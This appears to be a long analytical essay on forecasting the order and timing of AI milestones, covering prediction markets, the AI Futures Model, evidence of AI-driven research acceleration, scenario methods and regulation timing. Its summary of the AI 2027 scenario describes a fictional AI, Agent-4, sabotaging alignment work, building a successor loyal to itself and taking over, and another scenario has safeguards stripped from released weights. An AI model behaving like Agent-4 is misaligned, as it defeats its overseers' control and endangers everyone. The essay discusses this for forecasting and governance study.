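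Metaculus users' answers to a related question make that number hard to interpret. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked them about the four-year doubling alone, and in October 2025 they gave it a 43 percent chance before 2050. The doubling can't have a 57 percent chance of happening first by 2050 and only a 43 percent chance of happening by then at all. The numbers are consistent if the 57 percent applies only to futures in which growth speeds up that much. Multiplying them then gives about a 25 percent chance of a slow takeoff by 2050. But the two groups of forecasters differ and may have disagreed.

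Output may also be a poor measure of how gradually AI develops, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stays flat. The whole economy grows by 9 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and about 450 percent in the third. By Christiano's definition that is a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

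Any such question also needs a rule for what happens if neither event occurs. In May 2026, bets on the site Polymarket that Anthropic would go public before OpenAI were priced at 68.5 percent. Polymarket's *Will Anthropic or OpenAI IPO first* pays half to each side if neither company has gone public by the end of 2027. If traders saw a 20 percent chance of that, the half payment accounted for 10 points of the price, and they put the chance of Anthropic going first at only 58.5 percent. By June, after Anthropic had filed a draft registration, the price on Kalshi, another betting site, was 76 percent, according to Benzinga's *Who Will Make Their Public Debut First*.

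Organizers also have to define each event, and small differences in the definitions can reverse the order. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) found that Kalshi's contracts on the dates of these IPOs settle when a company confirms the offering, while Polymarket's settle when trading starts, usually a day or two later. With AI rules the difference can be much larger. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on an AI release, because the models had already been released.

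Forecasters can be confident about the order of two events without being confident about their dates. In 2026, Metaculus users gave a 0.5 percent chance that anyone would copy a human mind into a computer before AGI exists, though the middle half of their forecasts for AGI ran from 2028 to 2036. But an order doesn't give the length of the gap between two events, so Metaculus has separate questions about gaps. Its users' median for the time between the first "weakly general" AI and the first superintelligence was 28 months, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 8 months to almost 10 years. With a 28-month gap, a government that began a three-year effort to pass a rule when weakly general AI arrived would finish eight months after superintelligence arrived.

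## What does a forecast gain from an ordered list of milestones?

Metaculus users expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but a median doesn't explain why the gap should be 28 months rather than ten years. A sequence forecast can, because the forecaster lists milestones in order and estimates each gap from how fast research would go after the previous milestone. The best-developed example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*.

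### The milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, including deciding what to try | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI |
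| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | Outdo the best humans by twice the margin by which they outdo the median professional | The same as for TED-AI, but at this higher level |

The definitions fix the order of the milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, and an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task must match them at AI research. The definitions don't determine the time between milestones, which could be anything from weeks to decades.

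### How the model estimates each gap

The forecast for the Automated Coder starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model extends the trend to an estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would have. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's own help with research, which would bring it forward. It also assumes the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so the model draws them at random many times and collects the resulting dates.

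An Automated Coder can program experiments quickly, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results, a skill called research taste. The gap between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the company down.

Once AI does all the research, better AI has better research taste, which helps it to produce still better AI. But each discovery makes the next one harder to find. The balance between these effects determines b, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the one before. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The model behind *AI 2027* used about 0.7. The new model's median is 1.2, though the doublings got faster in 38 percent of its simulations. If the first doubling takes six months,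 ten doublings take 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. These times count only gains in taste, and growth in compute would shorten both.

The gaps are also related to each other. If AI helps research a lot, coding automation comes early and the later milestones follow quickly, because each simulation uses the same values at every stage. Only 17 percent of all simulations had a ratio as low as the one in *AI 2027*, but 35 percent of those that automated coding in 2027 did. Estimating each gap separately and adding up the medians would miss this. Kokotajlo isn't sure the relationship is real, though, because if coding automation takes longer, companies will have more chips by then, and the later stages could go extremely fast.

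### How the dates moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | None |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

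The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The delay came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. About two years of it came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding. The older model had left out diminishing returns, and it contained a bug.

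Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 months by Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also believed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, though he based it on his impression of the model rather than a measurement.

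The choice of horizon was the weakest part of the method, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two others. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and (u − 1) doubles every d months, the wait in months is

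d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift above 1. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. The required uplift is a guess, but raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift affects the date more. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low, and starting from 1.2 would add about a year.

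The full model gave Kokotajlo similar dates with all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because one person guessed the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarified that the forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were vague about this, so the rows of the table aren't perfectly comparable.

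Because the milestones are nested, evidence about a later one also changes the forecast for every earlier one. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50 percent chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The November forecast therefore also changes the expected date of the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's August median was January 2030. If a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027, an Automated Coder must be at least as likely to exist by then.

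### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The November change came mostly from METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with AI responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. They had revised their estimate of this speedup downward a year earlier.

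The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-times speedup, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026 gave later dates. Simple extrapolations, most of which ignore further acceleration, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters wrote quickly, warn of possible modeling errors, and have not settled why their model was wrong.

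The evidence has gaps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

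Outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. If better software and more training compute each normally contribute half of progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Software depends on research labor and compute for experiments. If those matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of three, or nine times. Cotra estimates roughly ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speedup in informal polls.

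Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such numbers are implausible. If AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. But the question compared OpenAI's latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever help the older model already gave.

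Tadepalli's other argument is stronger. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR ruled out only training compute as the main cause of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute on its old trend, tripling software progress takes a labor speedup of about 7.4. If experiment compute rises in step with labor, tripling both is enough. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. That would lengthen the gap before the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company can't keep adding compute as easily as it can run better models.

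### What a fixed order does to the calculation

Suppose a forecaster wants to put five events in order: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, TED-AI, a binding law on frontier AI and a serious AI accident. Five events have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The first three events are milestones whose definitions allow only one of their six possible orders, so 20 orders of the five events remain.

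Fixing the order of the milestones also changes the odds for the law. If all 120 orders were equally likely, the law would have an even chance of coming before TED-AI. Putting the milestones in order raises that chance to three-quarters, because three of the four places where the law can fall among them are before TED-AI. It lowers the law's chance of coming before the Automated Coder from one-half to one-quarter.

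The 20 orders aren't equally likely, because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the law has a hazard of 0.15 a year, as in the earlier illustration, it has a 36 percent chance of arriving during a three-year gap between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. In a one-year gap the chance is 14 percent, and in a three-month gap it is 4 percent. If the milestones come close together, the law will almost certainly come before all of them or after all of them.

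### Long chains of steps

An ordered list of milestones has a drawback when a forecast needs every step to happen, because the whole scenario can be unlikely even if each step is likely. A scenario with six steps, each 80 percent likely once the previous steps have happened, has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, chance of happening in full.

Critics call careless multiplication of the steps' probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy, because a skeptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to every step that sounds likely would give a scenario 26 percent if it were divided into six such steps and 7 percent if divided into twelve. People are also reluctant to give a step a probability as high as 97 percent. They tend to judge each step by today's conditions, although the sixth step matters only once the first five have happened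 and changed those conditions.

Multiplying the chances of each step as if they were independent can make a forecast much too low. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy, with a 95 percent chance of success at each of six steps, or hard, with a 65 percent chance at each. Seen from today, every step has an 80 percent chance, and multiplying these gives a 26 percent chance of completing all six. The correct figure is 41 percent, because each success is evidence that research is easy. After five successes, the sixth has a 91 percent chance. The outcome is more likely still if it can also happen without some of the steps.

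If multiplying the probabilities of the milestones makes an outcome look too unlikely, the error is in the probabilities used. A forecaster should estimate how likely the sixth step is in a world where the first five have happened, add the probabilities of alternative routes, and compare the result with a direct estimate of the outcome. Giving up on multiplication leads to overestimates, because a detailed story often sounds more believable than a vague one, although every added detail can only lower its probability. Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower a probability. If each new capability alarms governments more, a later step may be less likely than it seems today, because somebody may have stopped development by then.

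The AI Futures Model mostly avoids the fallacy because it estimates when each milestone arrives, not whether it does, and applies one set of assumptions to all the stages. But it leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so it can't give the overall chance that the sequence happens on time.

### Event trees and fault trees

Risk analysts in industries such as nuclear power have standard ways to handle branching chains of events. One is the event tree, which starts from one event and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions, taken in the order they come up. Each branch has its own probabilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dangerous capability arrives and there is a one-third chance that a rule is already in force. The developer's safeguards hold 95 percent of the time under the rule and 80 percent without it.

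| Rule in force when the capability arrives? | Safeguards hold? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31.7% |
| Yes | No | 1.7% |
| No | Yes | 53.3% |
| No | No | 13.3% |

The safeguards fail in 15 percent of cases, and most of those cases have no rule. The tree avoids the main error in long chains because the analyst has to give the safeguards a separate probability on each branch.

A fault tree works backward from a disaster to its causes, joining them with "or" where any one is enough and "and" where all are necessary. An ordinary "and" ignores the order of the causes, but sometimes only one order is dangerous. For example, a hospital may have a switch that starts a backup generator when the mains fail. The hospital loses power if the switch breaks before the mains fail, but not if it breaks afterward, because the generator is already running. Engineers handle such cases with a "priority-and",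 which counts the disaster only if the causes occur in the stated order.

The theft of an AI model could work the same way. A thief who copies a model's weights and then loses access has a dangerous copy only if the model gained a dangerous capability before the theft. Suppose the theft and the capability each have a 30 percent chance of happening during a year, are unrelated, and have constant hazards. An ordinary "and" gives a 9 percent chance of disaster, while a "priority-and", which counts only the dangerous order, gives 4.5 percent. With three such causes and only one dangerous order, the ordinary calculation would be six times too high.

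In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose adapting event trees, fault trees and similar tools to advanced AI. They found that published scenarios usually cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and leave out part of the path from the AI system to the harm. Published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input, and tend to neglect how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would build the scenarios and estimate the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The method can't supply the probabilities, because nobody has a record of how often safeguards hold against an AI more capable than any before it, as a nuclear engineer has for valve failures.

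### Do the milestones come close together?

Surveys are little help in judging the length of the gaps between milestones. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates for two nearly identical milestones were 69 years apart, and changing the form of the question moved one of those dates by 17 years. The gaps in the AI Futures Model are often only a year or two, which is too short to test by subtracting one survey date from another.

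The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also dated its events separately. Metaculus asks its users about the time between events, which is better, but their answers varied too widely to settle the matter. Newer surveys of AI company staff have the same problem with wording. Tadepalli suspects that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would hesitate to say it makes them 1,100 percent more productive, though the two mean the same thing.

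Forecasters disagree most about how long it will take to get from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Mowshowitz thinks the gap would be short, because a company could use an automated researcher to build better AI in general. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait usually dispute this step, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may take a long time to collect. METR studied only how fast AI research is going, so its findings should not change their minds about what comes afterward. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for TED-AI therefore rests on much weaker evidence than their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

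Ord also warns against assuming that capabilities arrive together. He compares a new superintelligence to a bright graduate, who may have more raw ability than anyone at the company but has never run one. Some experience comes only with time, because no number of copies of an AI can live through a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. Ord estimates that a superintelligence would need six months before it could do some senior jobs well, and up to 20 years for others. The definition of TED-AI allows the AI three months to prepare.

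Pooling what many copies learn, or practicing in simulations, could shorten the lag between AI taking over AI research and AI being able to do most other jobs. AI also does not need to run a company well to be dangerous. A planner should therefore estimate a separate date for each capability. If the lag for most jobs is five years, a law on replacing workers that takes three years to pass could arrive in time, even if legislators began only when AI had taken over AI research. They would have to start earlier on a law about AI-assisted cyberattacks, because the skills involved are close to the coding skills that AI gains first.

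## What does a written scenario show about timing, and how well have such scenarios done?

A list of milestones dates AI capabilities but leaves out how people react to them. The writer of a scenario also has to decide when a government learns of a new system, how it responds and whether it acts in time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) runs month by month through 2027 and then on to 2030.

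### Writing the future one period at a time

The authors wrote the story from the present up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The last column of the table shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it could without AI. The scenario assumes that algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress, so overall progress speeds up by less.

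| Date in the story | What happens | Algorithmic speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to help with its research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2 and keeps it secret | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 can do all the company's coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 |
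| October 2027 | A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | |

The dates up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute and test scores. In 2027, AI is speeding up its own development, which is much harder to predict. AI in the story goes that year from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, or in about ten weeks to five years.

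A story's dates are also hard to change. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says the team could easily adjust the compute figures late in the project. Moving the events of 2027 to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text, so the team made few such changes. The group's simulation, by contrast, has produced several new sets of dates since then.

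### The vote that divides the endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's monitoring finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when noise is added to it, which suggests that it has been sabotaging them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but DeepCent is only two months behind. An employee leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a committee of company leaders and officials to oversee OpenBrain. The committee splits 6–4 over whether to keep using Agent-4.

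In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. In December 2027, people lose their last plausible chance of controlling the future, and hardly anyone notices. AI cures diseases and builds robots until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. These two and a half years are the gap Kokotajlo described in 2020 between the point of no return and the takeover itself.

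In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. By December, DeepCent has caught up, but the president has used emergency powers to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which slowly restores its lead. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

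Lifland told AXRP that humanity needs some luck in the slowdown ending, because the company has only a few months to check that its new methods work. The team tried to write a longer and safer slowdown but couldn't make the international politics believable. Someone who forecasts only the probability of a good outcome might never notice that they can't describe how it would happen. Still, a writer failing to find a path is weak evidence that none exists, and in July 2026 the same group published a story with a ten-year delay.

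### Who knows what, and when

A written scenario can show who would know about a new AI capability and when, which a numerical forecast of superhuman coding in March 2027 doesn't include. In "AI 2027", about 200 people at OpenBrain, 50 US officials and a number of Chinese spies know in January what Agent-2 can do, but Congress and the public don't. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to the UK's AI safety testers before deployment, but it counts only outside releases as deployment, so the testers don't know either. The public first gets a version of Agent-3 in July, four months after the company began using it.

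These details affect which responses are possible. Congress starts demanding answers only after the leak in October 2027. If it then took three years to pass and enforce a law, as in the earlier illustrations, the law would take effect in October 2030, a few months after almost everyone is killed in the race ending. A rule that applied when companies release a model would not cover Agent-2, because OpenBrain uses it only internally.

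Some events in the story could only happen in one order. China can't steal Agent-2 before it exists, and nobody can leak a memo about evidence before the evidence is found. Other parts of the timing could have been written differently. DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from about six months in mid-2026 to two months when the committee votes, largely because of the theft. If OpenBrain had secured its data centers before February 2027, the committee might have had months to spare, and the vote might have gone differently.

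A reader can test such choices by changing one and working out what follows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the size of the lead, putting two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. In the original slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends all of October training a weaker model, which would lose it a one-month lead.

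### Why detail makes a story feel likely

Detail can also make a story more convincing than it should be. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

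They also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together.

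The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by providing a reason for it. Scenario writers give reasons for every event, so their readers are especially prone to this error. But the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. People who considered only the suspension may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't think of a cause, and a good narrative can correct that.

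Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in *AI 2027*. A story with several details that uncertain has almost no chance of coming true in full, so it makes more sense to judge its claims separately. AI is much more likely to develop goals its makers didn't intend than to develop any specific set of goals.

Writers can't solve this by including only likely events. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month would never include it, yet it has a 67 percent chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such surprises.

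Sarma and colleagues suggest using AI scenarios the way defense planners use a possible crisis over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that crisis without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would be very serious and demands a lot of preparation. Used this way, a scenario is useful even if it probably won't happen, although a government with a limited budget still needs a rough idea of which scenarios are more likely.

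### The year in the title

AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, although many readers thought the authors expected AGI in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30 percent, and the median falls in 2029.

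According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project began. When the story came out, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered moving the story a year later, but that would have taken a lot of work and changed few of its implications.

The confusion affected how newspapers reported the group's next forecast. Four of them compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gave with every input set to its median. The *Washington Post* also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. That made his forecast seem to slip about a year more than it had, because his old median was 2028, not 2027. The group added a note about the difference to the *AI 2027* website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

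### One path or several

Another way to avoid giving too much weight to one story is to write several that start from different assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems.

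The researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, sign a binding safety agreement. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

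They left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, for example, because misuse mattered more for policy. They didn't consider the combination unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

Yes-or-no questions also leave out the order of events. An agreement signed five years before AI automates research gives the same pair of answers as one signed five years after, so the researchers had to choose an order when they turned the combinations into stories.

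In the scenario called "Plateau", progress slows and a leading company gambles on one last, enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people have time to adapt to the AI they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor soon publishes the weights of a similar model. Outsiders remove the model's safeguards by December, and cyberattacks spread. Governments then ban the publication of such models, but nobody can recall the copies already released.

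The ending of "Plateau" depends on the result of an experiment, while the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee's decision. Governments can try to influence a decision like that, but they can only prepare for both possible results of the experiment.

Having several scenarios rather than one can also make it easier to tell which assumption was at fault when a scenario goes wrong. In "Plateau", progress has slowed even further by late 2026, when in reality it was speeding up. That counts against the assumption that AI would run out of useful training data, but not against the scenarios that assume faster progress.

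AI Futures Project's newer story, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the US and China act decisively, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say the scenario includes a verified deal between the two countries and a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely.

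If governments ignore this plan, later events can't show whether it was a good one, but readers can still check its starting assumptions. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. Four months after publication, members of the same group gave roughly even odds that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they are right, governments have less time to reach a deal than the story assumes.

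The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is its writers' best guess at how people could stay in control after the events of the first half. It isn't a recommendation, and the writers disagree with many of the choices the characters make.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress on a measure kept pace, and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. For instance, the scenario had a leading AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

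| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In February 2026 the two authors estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that rate, the story's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, which would move those events up to between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

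The overall score depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by type, gave 75 percent in February, and the median was 84 percent. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete has two scores because the published graph was faulty. That length was growing at 66 percent of the pace on the graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model.

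Then in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7-times speedup they had inferred from METR's study of Anthropic put reality five months ahead of the story. That figure could be far off because METR's estimate is very uncertain. But the result shows why one overall pace can be misleading. If every measure moved at 75 percent of the story's pace, events would happen late but in the right order, whereas if some measures are late and one is early, the order changes too.

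In the story, a speedup of that size comes around spring 2027, at about the time Agent-3 takes over all coding. In reality, it came by autumn 2026. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was still November 2027. A government waiting for AI to replace a company's programmers before preparing for faster progress may therefore have waited too long.

Other parts of the order have held up. In the story's account of 2025, coding agents begin to change programmers' work while general personal assistants struggle to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that both predictions were right, noting that Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits the story with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.

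Most of the people grading the story also wrote it. Sarma and colleagues want independent organizations to test influential AI forecasts, which would help here. The grades so far also cover the easiest part, where the authors were mostly extending trends. The theft, the evidence against Agent-4 and the committee's vote are all set in 2027, so the story's most important claims about order are still untested.

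### Two older stories

Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but predicted $100 million training runs, broad controls on exports of AI chips, and models that reason step by step before answering. Predicting those developments doesn't show that a writer can put a whole decade of events in the right order.

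Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) shows how a scenario can get the order of events wrong. The story covers the 2020s through the 2040s and beyond. Around 2035, a chatbot reads about how language models are trained and realizes that it is one. But when Hobbhahn published the story, ChatGPT could already tell users that it was a language model and explain how it had been trained. The story therefore places every event it dates between 2022 and 2035 before something that had already happened.

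ChatGPT's developers had trained it to describe itself, which is less impressive than the discovery in the story. But models have gained knowledge of themselves gradually through training, probably without a single moment of realization. Writers of stories with dates need events, so they can easily turn a slow change into a sudden one and put it in the wrong decade. Anyone who took the chatbot's discovery as an early warning would have been waiting for a change that was already under way.

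## Has regulation come before or after jumps in AI capability?

In *AI 2027*, Congress starts asking questions only after a dangerous system exists. Nobody can check that yet, but there is a short record to compare it with, because lawmakers have been writing rules for AI since 2021, while companies have released much more capable systems. Which came first depends on the dates chosen, since rules and capabilities both develop in stages.

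### Rules and capabilities each have several dates

An official body proposes a rule, a legislature passes it, it comes into force, and later an agency gains the power to punish anyone who breaks it. These steps can be years apart. AI capabilities also arrive in stages. A capability first exists when a company finishes training a model that has it. The company's staff then use the model, the company releases it, and eventually another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do much the same. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Meta published the weights of a comparable model in July 2024, almost two years after GPT-4 was trained.

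*Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983), by the computer scientist James Allen, lists the thirteen ways two stretches of time can be related. One can end before the other begins, or just as it begins. They can overlap, with one starting first and the other ending last. One can fall inside the other, sharing its start, its end or neither. Each of these six relations also works with the two stretches swapped, and in the thirteenth the stretches are identical.

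The order is clear only if an agency can enforce a rule before any company has trained a model with the capability, or if open-weight copies of such a model exist before anyone proposes the rule. The development of GPT-4 overlapped with that of the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. EU governments agreed on a draft of those rules in November 2022, three months after OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but four months before the public could use it. Enforcement began in August 2026, more than three years after the release.

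The right pair of dates to compare depends on the danger. A rule against the theft of model weights has to work from the day training ends, when there is first something to steal, while a rule against misuse by the public can wait until the release.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the claim that law lags

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a problem that writers on AI law still cite. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

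If Collingridge is right, regulators will usually act either before they know enough to write a good rule or after the technology has become hard to change. But his argument assumes that control gets steadily harder as a technology ages, and sometimes it doesn't. Refrigerators and aerosol cans had relied on CFCs for decades, yet rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, because scientists had shown that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer and manufacturers had substitutes. With AI, the difficulty also depends on how a model is released. A company can replace a model on its own servers within a day, even if millions of people use it, but it can't replace the copies people have made of published weights, however little anyone has learned about the model. Governments can also learn some of what they need to know early, by testing models before release.

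The other common claim is that law lags behind technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that this is true of AI because lawmaking takes years while the technology changes within months. It cites the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass.

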